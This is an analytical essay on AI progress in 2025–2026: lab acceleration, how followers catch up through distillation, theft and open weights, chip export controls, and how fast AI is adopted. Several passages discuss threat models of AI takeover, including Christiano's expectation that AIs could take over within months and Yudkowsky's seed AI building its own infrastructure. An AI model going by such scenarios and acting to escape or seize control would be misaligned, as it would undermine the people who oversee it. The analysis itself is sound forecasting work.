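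METR guessed that by October 2026 perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI would have been making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. METR also concluded that changes in the growth of training compute could not explain the acceleration, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this.

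If the estimate is roughly right, Hanson's expectation that harder problems would cancel out the benefit of greater intelligence has not held so far. But this doesn't show that r is above 1, because the first useful AI assistant speeds up research even if each later improvement helps less. Progress would have to keep accelerating without more chips to show that the process sustains itself, and the leading labs have been adding chips all along.

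The report changed minds beyond the AI Futures Project. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, and thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano had been the leading advocate of slow takeoff, although by "slow" he meant gradual, not that people would have decades. His new view fits badly with his old definition, since world output is growing at nowhere near 19% a year. He fears a takeover by the AIs themselves, which doesn't imply that one lab would defeat the others.

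### Are the leads at the top widening?

The acceleration at Anthropic should turn the same lead in time into a larger lead in points. A lab three months behind is about four points behind if progress is 15 points a year, and about seven if it is 29. If only the leader has accelerated, the gap should grow much faster.

The best public comparison is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale. In a September 2026 data note, Epoch AI found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In mid-August, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the best score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November, *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the model had set a record of 174, five points above the previous best, OpenAI's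 GPT-6 Astra. The best score thus rose 13 points in less than three months, nearly a year's progress at the old rate, though new models arrive in bursts and a few months are too short to establish a trend.

Five points would have been a lead of about four months at the old rate. On 17 November, eight days after Anthropic's release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record.

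This tie suggests that OpenAI may have accelerated too, either because its own models help its researchers just as much or because the two companies learn from each other. If Anthropic had gained 29 points a year since October 2025 while OpenAI had continued at 15, Anthropic would have gained about 15 points on OpenAI in 13 months. Unless it had started far behind, it would now be far ahead. Anthropic's internal index is not the same as Epoch AI's, so the comparison is rough, but such a large difference should be visible. Chinese developers were about four months behind on the same index in August, but they are still competitive.

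If so, this is a case Brown left out, in which self-improvement is easy enough to speed up progress but does so at several labs at once. Hanson would then have been too pessimistic about self-improvement but right, so far, that its gains are shared.

Public scores are an unreliable guide to the size of a lead, because an internal lead could grow for months without showing in them. Epoch AI can only test models that people outside the labs can use. Companies keep stronger ones for themselves, and a lab that wanted to use its lead for research might release less. METR examined one company in depth, but nobody has published a comparable study of its rivals.

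The tie might also be misleading because of how an intelligence explosion would unfold. If the leader of the two labs in the table had a head start of one month instead of six, with r still at 2, it would be only about 11% ahead after the first month, which an index might not detect. It would be twice as good as its rival by month 18 and more than nine times as good by month 20. Most of the widening would happen in the last few weeks, so if r is well above 1, two labs could look level until shortly before one pulled away.

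## Can the leader keep rivals from catching up?

OpenAI matched Anthropic's record on Epoch AI's index eight days after Anthropic set it. Nobody can copy a leading model in eight days, so OpenAI had either made the same progress independently or been learning from its rivals all along. A leader can do little about a rival's talent, but it can try to stop the rival from learning. In 1997 Feynman thought this would fail, because a leader has to exploit each advance to pay for the next one, and doing so shows everyone else "which way to run". His evidence was the weapons of the Second World War. AI is a closer test of his argument, because the dates of its breakthroughs are known and some of the followers have published how they caught up.

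### How know-how gets out

The easiest thing for a follower to learn is that something can be done at all. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile. Its best example is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which won a contest to predict protein shapes in late 2020. For months outsiders knew its design only in outline, but a small academic team used that outline to build a rival, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90%, and may have used only half the computing power. Feynman had said that followers would know "at least the vague outlines of what works", and in this case the outlines were enough to come close to the leader's result but not to match it.

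Published papers give followers more detail, but the leader can read them too. Epoch AI thinks this limits most forms of catch-up. If the leader and a lab with a tenth of its computing power both learn a technique that makes training twice as efficient, the gap between them is still tenfold. The gap narrows only if the information helps the follower more than it helps the leader.

Staff who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, including which experiments failed, so they are the best source on Feynman's blind alleys. But they also move towards the leaders, who pay more. Epoch AI estimates that a junior researcher earns about $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

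A follower can use distillation without any contact with the leader's staff. It puts many questions to the leader's model, the "teacher", and trains its own model to give similar answers. (Strictly, distillation means training on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word, which outsiders usually cannot see.) DeepSeek showed how well this can work by using its own R1 as the teacher. About 800,000 examples were enough to give smaller models from Alibaba, another Chinese company, much of R1's ability. On AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, R1 scored 79.8%, a student model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%. So the follower still needs a large enough model, and copying alone will not take it past the teacher.

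A rival can also steal methods or a model's trained parameters, known as weights. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. A thief can run a model as soon as they have its weights, but stolen methods, though slower to put to use, help more with building later models. Successful thieves have good reason to keep quiet, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common theft is.

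Finally, a developer can publish its own model's weights. Anyone can then run, modify or distil the model, and the developer cannot take it back. If a follower does this, everyone else gets a model as capable as the follower's, so the number of groups close to the leader can grow very quickly.

Catching up would take time even if a follower learned everything about a new model on the day it came out. The follower would still have to train its own model, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months, and the leader would keep working during those months.

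### From o1 to R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, the first major reasoning model. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 would place among the top 500 students in the United States in a qualifier for the Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to improve the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes on the way to an answer. Scores rose with more of this training and with more time to think about each question, the company reported. It did not disclose which problems it had used, how it had set the rewards or how large the model was.

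OpenAI charged users for o1's reasoning but did not let them read it. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found this frustrating and quoted OpenAI's reasons, which included "competitive advantage". OpenAI had thus told its rivals which method worked while trying to keep them from learning how to carry it out.

DeepSeek showed a preview of its own reasoning model ten weeks later. The full model, R1, followed on 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1-preview, with its weights and a paper that explained much of what OpenAI had left out. DeepSeek started from V3, a general model it had published in December, and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. The model wrote a group of solutions to each problem, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. DeepSeek gave this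 version, R1-Zero, no worked examples of reasoning, yet its score on AIME rose from about 16% to 71%. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages, so for R1 the team began with a few thousand readable examples, then alternated the R1-Zero method with ordinary training on selected answers.

DeepSeek invented the comparison of answers within a group and published it in February 2024, seven months before o1. The company was already working on roughly the right approach, so it might have built a reasoning model without OpenAI's example. But several other labs followed within months, which makes it more likely that the example mattered. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced OpenAI's method within about two weeks of o1's announcement. Anthropic released no reasoning model until February 2025, so if the rumour is true, the public record made it look about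 ten times slower than it was.

DeepSeek's training costs have been widely quoted, often without their caveats. Its technical report on V3 put the cost of training the model at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure excludes earlier research and experiments, so it is not the full cost of developing the ability to train V3. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the team reported that turning V3 into R1 cost a further $294,000. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth as much computing power as o1, but calls its figure for o1 speculative.

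The excluded experiments would include any dead ends a follower ran into. Feynman expected a follower to skip these, and it probably does skip some. But Epoch AI finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so a follower that knows which direction to take still has most of the research to do.

OpenAI, whose terms forbid competitors to distill its models, told the *Financial Times* within days of R1's release that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had done so. It did not publish the evidence. DeepSeek said during *Nature*'s peer review that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though V3 had learned from web pages that included AI-written text. Distillation may have improved V3, but it is a weak explanation for R1's reasoning, because OpenAI had hidden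 o1's chain of thought and R1-Zero improved by having its answers checked. Hiding the reasoning did not protect OpenAI's advantage for long, because the basic idea was simple enough for others to work out.

R1 also fits Bostrom's reply to Feynman that followers are still behind the leader's current position. OpenAI had announced o3, a much stronger successor to o1, a month before R1 came out.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

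A year later, in February 2026, Anthropic made a more specific accusation, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to distill its Claude models on a large scale. Epoch AI estimated how much data MiniMax might have obtained from its alleged ten million or more exchanges with Claude. At about 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) each, the exchanges would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek had needed to pass R1's reasoning on to smaller models. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, thought so much data could meaningfully improve a model.

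The count comes from Anthropic, which competes with all three companies, and it shows only how much they could have copied. Olmo 3, an openly documented model whose training included distillation, provides better evidence of how much distillation helps. It beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data. Other improvements contributed too, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. It guesses that distillation reduces a tenfold disadvantage in computing power severalfold but does not remove it. The savings are much larger for a company that wants only a narrow ability, such as school mathematics.

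Distillation also leaves the follower dependent on the leader. Lambert objects that reasoning across many kinds of tasks usually requires large-scale trial and error by the model itself, so the follower still has to build its own training system. A leader can also stop the copying by keeping its best model private.

### How far behind the followers are

Lead time is usually measured by taking a follower's score and counting how long ago a leader first reached it. Raschka (2026) did this in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* for 3 December 2026, using an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

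These figures depend on the day of the count, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), when the company was 52 days behind by the same count. The open-weight lag measures how long an ability takes to reach everybody, and the leader's nearest rival will usually have it sooner.

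The measured gap depends even more on the choice of test. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model looked about two months behind the leaders. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts it eight months behind. On a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On an unpublished programming test, the scores were 44% and 60%. CAISI had fixed its list of tests in advance, so it did not select tests for V4 Pro's poor results.

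In *How far behind are open models?*, Ihle and colleagues (2026) found that, across 17 benchmarks, open-weight models were four to six months behind closed models on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The gap is probably smaller on public tests because developers train, deliberately or not, on material that resembles them. The private figures may be somewhat too high, because outside companies often run the open-weight models for these tests and may run them badly, and because some developers of closed models have had access to supposedly private questions.

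Ihle and colleagues found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since. A month before R1, by contrast, V3 had only just matched GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already seven months old, according to SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* (2026). One would expect this pattern if a new idea is easier to copy than advantages built up over years. Followers caught up quickly on reasoning while the idea was new and cheap to apply, and fell back when progress again depended more on computing power and data. Feynman's claim seems to hold best just after a breakthrough.

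Open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity matters more for a leader that might want to attack or disarm others. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) reports Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3, from Zhipu AI, matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. In July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, had put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute's tests included 70 separate tasks and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

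Part of the cyber lag may be a choice. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot then deliberately reduced its next model's ability to write working attacks before publishing the weights, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). A developer that removes an ability before release presumably still has the version that includes it.

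| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models on a broad index | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | The same, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| NIST, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading US models | About 8 months |
| Ihle and colleagues, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on public tests | 4–6 months |
| Ihle and colleagues, 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on private tests | 8–10 months |
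| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyber | 4–7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models on cyber | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models on a broad index | 93 days |

All these figures measure the lag from when the public could first use the leader's model, although the lab had it earlier. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, then released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public in June. Amazon published Ergo's weights 175 days after Fable 5 had reached the same level. If Mythos Preview would have scored as well as Fable 5, the true lag behind Anthropic was seven or eight months, not six, plus however long Anthropic had Mythos Preview before announcing it.

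Benchmarks also don't measure some of the leaders' strengths. They tend to use tasks whose answers a computer can check, which developers can easily train on. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs, which have more paying customers, could pull ahead by training directly on those customers' feedback. Ihle and colleagues expect the gap to be larger on real work than in their private tests, though they call this speculation.

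Followers have private models too, as the rumour about Anthropic and o1 illustrates, so the gap between two labs' best internal models could be larger or smaller than the public gap. The public figures probably understate the lead, because the leader has the most to lose from distillation, while a follower gains attention and customers by releasing its best work quickly.

### Knowing how without having the means

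In 1997, list members knew that a lack of tools could delay the first assembler, but they expected the shortage to end once assemblers could copy themselves. AI models are just as easy to copy, but they run on chips that are hard to reproduce. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars and take years to build.

Know-how can spread without the chips needed to use it. If a follower steals the leader's best model and all its methods on the day the leader finishes them, the follower is zero months behind by the usual measure. But if the leader has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies of the same artificial researcher and test far more of their ideas, so the gap will open again. Bostrom and Feynman argued about how quickly a secret would get out, but in this case the leader keeps an advantage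 even after the secret has leaked.

Epoch AI calculates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic's spending rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

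Resources matter much less for a single dangerous act than for a race. AISI estimated that one attempt at its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. A leader with most of the world's chips might therefore stay far ahead in research and still be unable to prevent others from doing serious harm.

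#### American controls on chips

To keep the means of building advanced AI from spreading, the US Commerce Department began in October 2022 to require licences for exporting the most capable AI chips to China, along with much of the equipment for making them. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and how fast they exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the main supplier, then designed the H800 for China, which kept most of the computing speed of its best chip but exchanged data more slowly. A year later the department changed the rule to cover the H800 too. DeepSeek trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s, so R1 is poor evidence that the controls had failed. It shows what a good team could do with nearly the best chips, which it could buy because the first rule was badly written.

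The policy has changed repeatedly since then. In April 2025 the US government also restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the new rule, and a few months later it allowed sales again. That December President Trump said he would permit exports of the more powerful H200. Export controls protect a leader less when the government keeps changing them than when rivals expect them to last.

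The best evidence that the controls have some effect comes from the companies they are meant to slow down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Tang Jie of Zhipu AI said more recently that the gap with the United States might be widening. Both may have had reasons to say so, since stressing obstacles helps a company that wants government help or patient investors.

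It is much harder to say how many months the controls have added. American labs raise more money, attract more researchers and have more customers, so they would probably lead in computing power even without controls. Epoch AI thinks the overall gap in computing has stayed roughly constant, which would explain why the gap in ability has not changed much. The controls' full effect may also take years to appear. Bogaart and colleagues say new AI computing capacity doubles every nine months, so any chips a company stockpiled before a ban soon make up only a small part of what it needs.

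Despite export controls, Chinese labs can still smuggle chips, rent them through cloud companies in other countries or buy Chinese ones. Epoch AI expects the gap to narrow only slightly over the next two or three years, but finds the longer run hard to predict because China may eventually make enough good chips of its own. If Amodei is right that the decisive AI systems are a year or two away, his case for the controls depends only on those two or three years. If the systems take a decade, the controls could leave China with a chip industry that no longer depends on other countries.

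#### China's draft controls on know-how

On 16 October 2026, China published its own draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. New open-source exports would have a simpler licensing process. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

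The American controls restrict machines, whereas China's draft mostly restricts knowledge. Restricting knowledge would make sense for a country that expects to have methods worth protecting, even if it is behind overall. The draft could also distort the lag figures, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. If licensing delayed their release by three months, the open-weight lag would grow by three months even though the companies had not slowed down. The draft does not restrict access to models through websites, apps or programming interfaces, so foreign companies could still distil Chinese models, as Chinese companies have allegedly distilled American ones.

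### What a leader gives away by selling

Feynman challenged anyone to explain how a leader could profit from an advance without giving away clues. Bostrom answered with his example of medicines that others could make only at great cost, arguing that a pill reveals little about how it was made. He added that a leader could also sell things that only nanotechnology could make "without revealing too much about how we bootstraped the tools" (his spelling).

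Selling access to an AI model helps rivals in a way that selling a pill doesn't, because they can train their own models on its answers. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning to limit what rivals could learn from it, but they matched o1 within months anyway.

Selling only to trusted customers gives away less. Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview to protect software rather than to keep a commercial lead, but the restriction tests the same idea. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports that defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 weaknesses in critical software. About five months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself, and anyone could download it. The restriction did not stop the ability from spreading, but defenders did useful work in those months.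 Uren (2026) therefore went too far in arguing that June, in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, that progress in open-weight models made it pointless to debate whether to withhold such systems.

Bostrom's argument works best for a leader that keeps the model to itself and sells only what the model produces, such as a drug, a chip design or profitable trades. Rivals would then have none of the model's answers to train on. They might not even know which line of research to pursue, since a new drug could have come from good chemists. The leader could also use the model to improve its own research, as the leading labs already do with the models they sell. Epoch AI expects this to become a large advantage within a few years, because a lab with more chips can run more artificial researchers, and the gap in ability could widen even if the gap in chips stayed the same.

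Secrecy is expensive, however, and Feynman was right that the leader needs money. A lab that spends $40 billion a year on computing has to earn it from customers or raise it from investors, who will want to see what they are paying for. A lab that withholds its best model also loses feedback from users and lets a rival with a slightly worse model take its customers. It could bear these losses for a few months. To withhold the model for much longer, it would need either a very rich backer or a model that could earn billions without customers using it directly.

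## Does an invention change the economy as fast as it is made?

A lab that kept its best model from every rival would still have to put it to use, and Max More thought this would be slow. In his comment for Hanson's 1998 discussion of the singularity, he separated two assumptions that enthusiasts tended to make together: that human-level AI leads quickly and almost automatically to superintelligence, and that superintelligence then changes everything within hours, days or at most a few weeks. More doubted the first and found the second "even more doubtful".

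### More's surge

Max More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity." He argued that a superintelligence would need plenty of money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines. It would have to run experiments and wait for the results. Physical changes would take time too, unless advanced nanotechnology and robots already existed. It would speed up the organisations around it a little, but it would mostly have to work at their pace.

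His evidence was that businesses had used computers for decades, but their productivity had seemed to improve only in the previous few years, as they reorganised their work to suit the machines. The economist Robert Solow had noticed the delay in 1987, when he wrote that people could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics".

More accepted that millions of very fast human-level minds working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", but he still expected no radical break with the past. He also thought that a few such minds alone would make little difference. That last claim looks weaker now because AI models are easy to copy. A lab with one model as good as a human researcher can run as many copies as its chips allow, so the stage with only a few such minds might be very short. His point about cooperation holds up better, since a lab that can copy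 its model still has to persuade a hospital to use it.

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford added that anyone who raced ahead of humanity could command physical power only by dealing with everyone else. If so, slow adoption is also an argument against dominance, because anyone seeking it would depend on people who can refuse to cooperate.

### Two speeds

Anders Sandberg wrote that if technology accumulates faster than it spreads, the differences between groups will grow. He asked whether this might end with "just one small group" dominating everyone technologically.

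A new technology usually spreads along an S-shaped curve. At first only enthusiasts and rich buyers have it. Use then rises quickly and levels off once most people who want the technology have it. Sandberg's example was the mobile phone, which Swedes still called the yuppie's teddy bear because almost only the rich had owned one in the 1980s. By 1998 a sizeable share of Swedes had one, and it no longer showed status. He also pointed to a graph in which newer technologies had spread faster than older ones.

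In the simplest S-curve model, people adopt a technology when they meet someone who already has it. If s is the share of people who use it, s grows at a rate proportional to s × (1 − s). Growth is slow at the start because there are few users to learn from, fastest when half of people use it, and slow again at the end because few people are left to adopt it.

Faster adoption does not guarantee smaller differences, because inventions may also arrive faster. Bostrom's point about design cycles applies to the public as well as to rival developers. When each generation of technology is shorter, people who adopt as quickly as before fall more generations behind.

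Sandberg thought several forces would limit the gap. Scientists publish their results, and a group that teaches others gains better customers and partners. He also thought no small group could get far ahead in everything, because projects need specialists in more fields as knowledge grows. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely was somewhere between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy. AI threatens the argument about specialists more than the others. A lab whose model is an expert in every field could use it in place of the specialists it lacks, though it would still have to buy chips and electricity.

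Hal Finney foresaw "social shear" when ideas moved faster than society. In mechanics, shear occurs when neighbouring layers of a material slide past each other at different speeds. Groups in a society can also adopt an invention at very different speeds, which an average rate can hide. Vinge, replying to Sandberg, similarly imagined something like a third world spread through every country, perhaps "city block by city block", with acute social strains.

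### Could a new mind build its own infrastructure?

Vinge thought old institutions would hold new technology back only briefly. He expected an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, in which new systems would be so much better and so easy to install that people would have to adopt them, however much they had invested in the old ones. AI models partly fit this description. A company that already uses a developer's model over the internet can switch to the next version without installing anything, but it cannot change its staff's habits, its contracts or its legal duties as easily.

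He told Benford it seemed plausible that superhuman beings would soon have "their own infrastructure" and would not depend much on the people they left behind. He disagreed with More and still expected the transition to be extremely fast, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer.

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, tried to explain how this could happen. He expected a seed AI to get stuck until it understood its own architecture, then quickly surpass human ability and stop only when it was intelligent enough to build "rapid infrastructure", such as nanotechnology. He expected this jump partly because the AI would have spare hardware. If the first crude AI needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain, and then became as efficient as a brain, it could run its original mind on 1% of its hardware and use the rest to become more intelligent. Yudkowsky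 conceded that More might be right and that an AI could stall at about human level, but he thought this could last ten years at most.

Most of this answers More's first doubt, about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. On the second, More had already made an exception for a world where nanotechnology and robots came first. He and Yudkowsky therefore disagreed mainly about how a superintelligence without such tools would get its first ones. Even if it knew how to build an assembler, it would need a laboratory, materials and probably people to run the experiments. All of More's obstacles apply at this stage, but few still apply once the AI has machines that can build more machines. Slow institutions might then delay it only for the time needed to get the first tools, say two years, rather than for the decades that companies took to make good use of computers. Neither More nor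 Yudkowsky had a way to estimate that delay.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky both accepted part of the adoption objection for nanotechnology without superintelligence. In the same discussion, Bostrom wrote that without superintelligence it would presumably take several years before nanotechnology made most things, because complex machines are hard to design. Yudkowsky called it "very slightly plausible" that somebody would get nanotechnology far ahead of everyone else and take control of the material world, because he did not think programming such machines would be easy enough. Their confidence in a sudden transformation therefore depended on a superintelligence that could design the machines.

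### Ding's theory of who gains

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that how well a country adopts new technology can decide whether it becomes the leading power. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) is about general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and work well with other advances.

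Ding thinks a general-purpose technology raises productivity only after decades, as firms throughout the economy learn to use it. The country that spreads it most widely grows faster than its rivals for a long time, and eventually turns its wealth into military and political influence. A few brilliant inventors are not enough for this. The country also needs what Ding calls skill infrastructure, the education and training that give large numbers of ordinary engineers the relevant skills. Ding disagrees with the many scholars who have held that a country rises by dominating the new, fast-growing industries of its time, called leading sectors.

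He tests the theory on three industrial revolutions:

- In the first, Britain mechanised many industries, helped by a large class of mechanical and civil engineers. Some of them learned from evening lectures at mechanics' institutes.
- In the second, Germany had the celebrated chemists and dominated the chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead in productivity. American manufacturers had spread machine tools and interchangeable parts across many industries.
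- In the third, Japanese firms led in consumer electronics in the 1980s, and many people expected Japan to overtake the United States. Computers spread more widely in the American economy, and the expected change of leadership never came.

Britain is the weakest test, because it also invented much of the machinery and led the new industries, so both theories predict the same winner. The other two cases separate invention from adoption much better. But three cases are few, and much else was happening in each country. In an interview with the Brussels think tank ECIPE (2025), Ding said he was asking how technology drove Britain's rise, if it did, rather than offering an overall explanation of why Britain became a great power.

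In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2025), Drezner, Wei and colleagues debated Ding's book with him. David Kang objected that Japan had far too few people to match the American economy. He also blamed Japan's politics, saying that its economy grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019 because it avoided reforms. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of American output per person to draw level. Ding answered that power depends on efficiency as well as size. At its peak in the early 1990s, Japan had reached about 85% of American output per person and 71% of total American output. China has reached about 65% of total American output, but only about 16% of American output per person.

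Daniel Drezner's criticism matters more for AI. He argued that the theory explains the past but is of limited use for predicting the future, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which technologies will be general-purpose. He added that if adoption takes decades, few politicians have a reason to plan for it. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen wanted Ding to specify beforehand which institutions work well, since the theory is hard to disprove if institutions are judged effective because adoption followed. Ding accepted that the institutions had changed in form, from evening lectures to computer science degrees, but said that their function had stayed the same.

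If Ding is right, a country can lose the race to invent an AI system and still gain the most from it, so training engineers would matter more than guarding secrets. He thinks the United States is currently better placed than China because it is better at spreading computing skills through its economy, whereas Amodei's confidence in the United States depends on chips. Under Ding's theory, a first move is also unlikely to be decisive, because an invention hardly affects national power until many firms use it.

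### AI as a normal technology

The best-known current argument similar to More's objection is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish the invention of new AI methods from innovation, which turns those methods into products. Adoption is a decision by a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the growth of adoption across a society, which may require companies to change their structure and societies to change their norms and laws. The term does not refer here to rivals catching up.

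Each stage between an invention and its economic effects takes time. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay of the same name, Narayanan stresses the gap between models and products, since a model's test scores do not show whether a product built on it will be useful. He expects AI's effects to unfold over decades. The essay gives electricity as a precedent. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners had to redesign whole factories to benefit.

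Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital. After failures like this, people are right to demand evidence before they trust the next program, and gathering that evidence takes time.

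In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor warn readers not to judge their thesis by the quality of the latest model. They found it strange that interest in their original essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. By the same reasoning, the much stronger models of 2026 do not refute the thesis. But they acknowledge that their view can seem almost tautological. If no new capability counts against it, the fair test is how long people take to use what AI can already do.

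The critics mostly argue from AI that does not exist yet. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) attributes the essay's popularity mainly to wishful thinking, which would not make the essay false, and stresses how much superintelligent AI could change. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will begin to improve itself within 2 to 10 years. The resulting models would be so capable that today's estimates of AI's limits would no longer matter. This argument is close to Yudkowsky's reply to More, with a date added. Like that reply, it does not account for the fact that even a very capable model has to get its first factories and laboratories from people who own them.

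A stronger reply is suggested by Wei and Solingen, who asked Ding whether AI might differ from earlier technologies because it replaces workers, so that its ability to copy itself would drive its spread. Ding's bottleneck is a shortage of people with the right skills. A steam engine needs an engineer, but an AI that can do an engineer's job has the skill itself. It could also help with the reorganisation that companies found so hard with computers. New companies could build around AI from the start and take customers from older ones, so AI could spread even if the older companies did not change.

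This reply requires only AI that can do whole jobs reliably, not superintelligence. The reply is strongest for software and advice that customers can buy online. A new hospital or airline built around AI would still need licences, buildings and the public's trust.

### What the figures for 2026 measure

So far, organisations have adopted AI slowly. A quarter of US businesses use it, according to Census Bureau data that Fortune reported in December 2026. Gallup reported in November that 16% of US employees use it daily, and McKinsey reported in August that 37% of the firms it surveyed saw an effect on profit.

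These three figures measure different things. The share of businesses using AI counts a corner shop the same as a large bank, and a business is included even if only one team uses AI. Gallup's figure is about people and better shows how deeply AI has entered ordinary work, though a daily user may only be asking for help with an email. Narayanan and Kapoor had stressed the same difference with older figures from August 2024, when 40% of US adults used generative AI but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

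Profit is a poor measure of economic change. If every firm in an industry uses AI to cut costs, competition may force them all to lower prices, so customers gain and profits stay the same. The McKinsey figure may therefore understate AI's effect on productivity. It could also overstate the effect, because a firm can report an effect on profit after saving a trivial amount.

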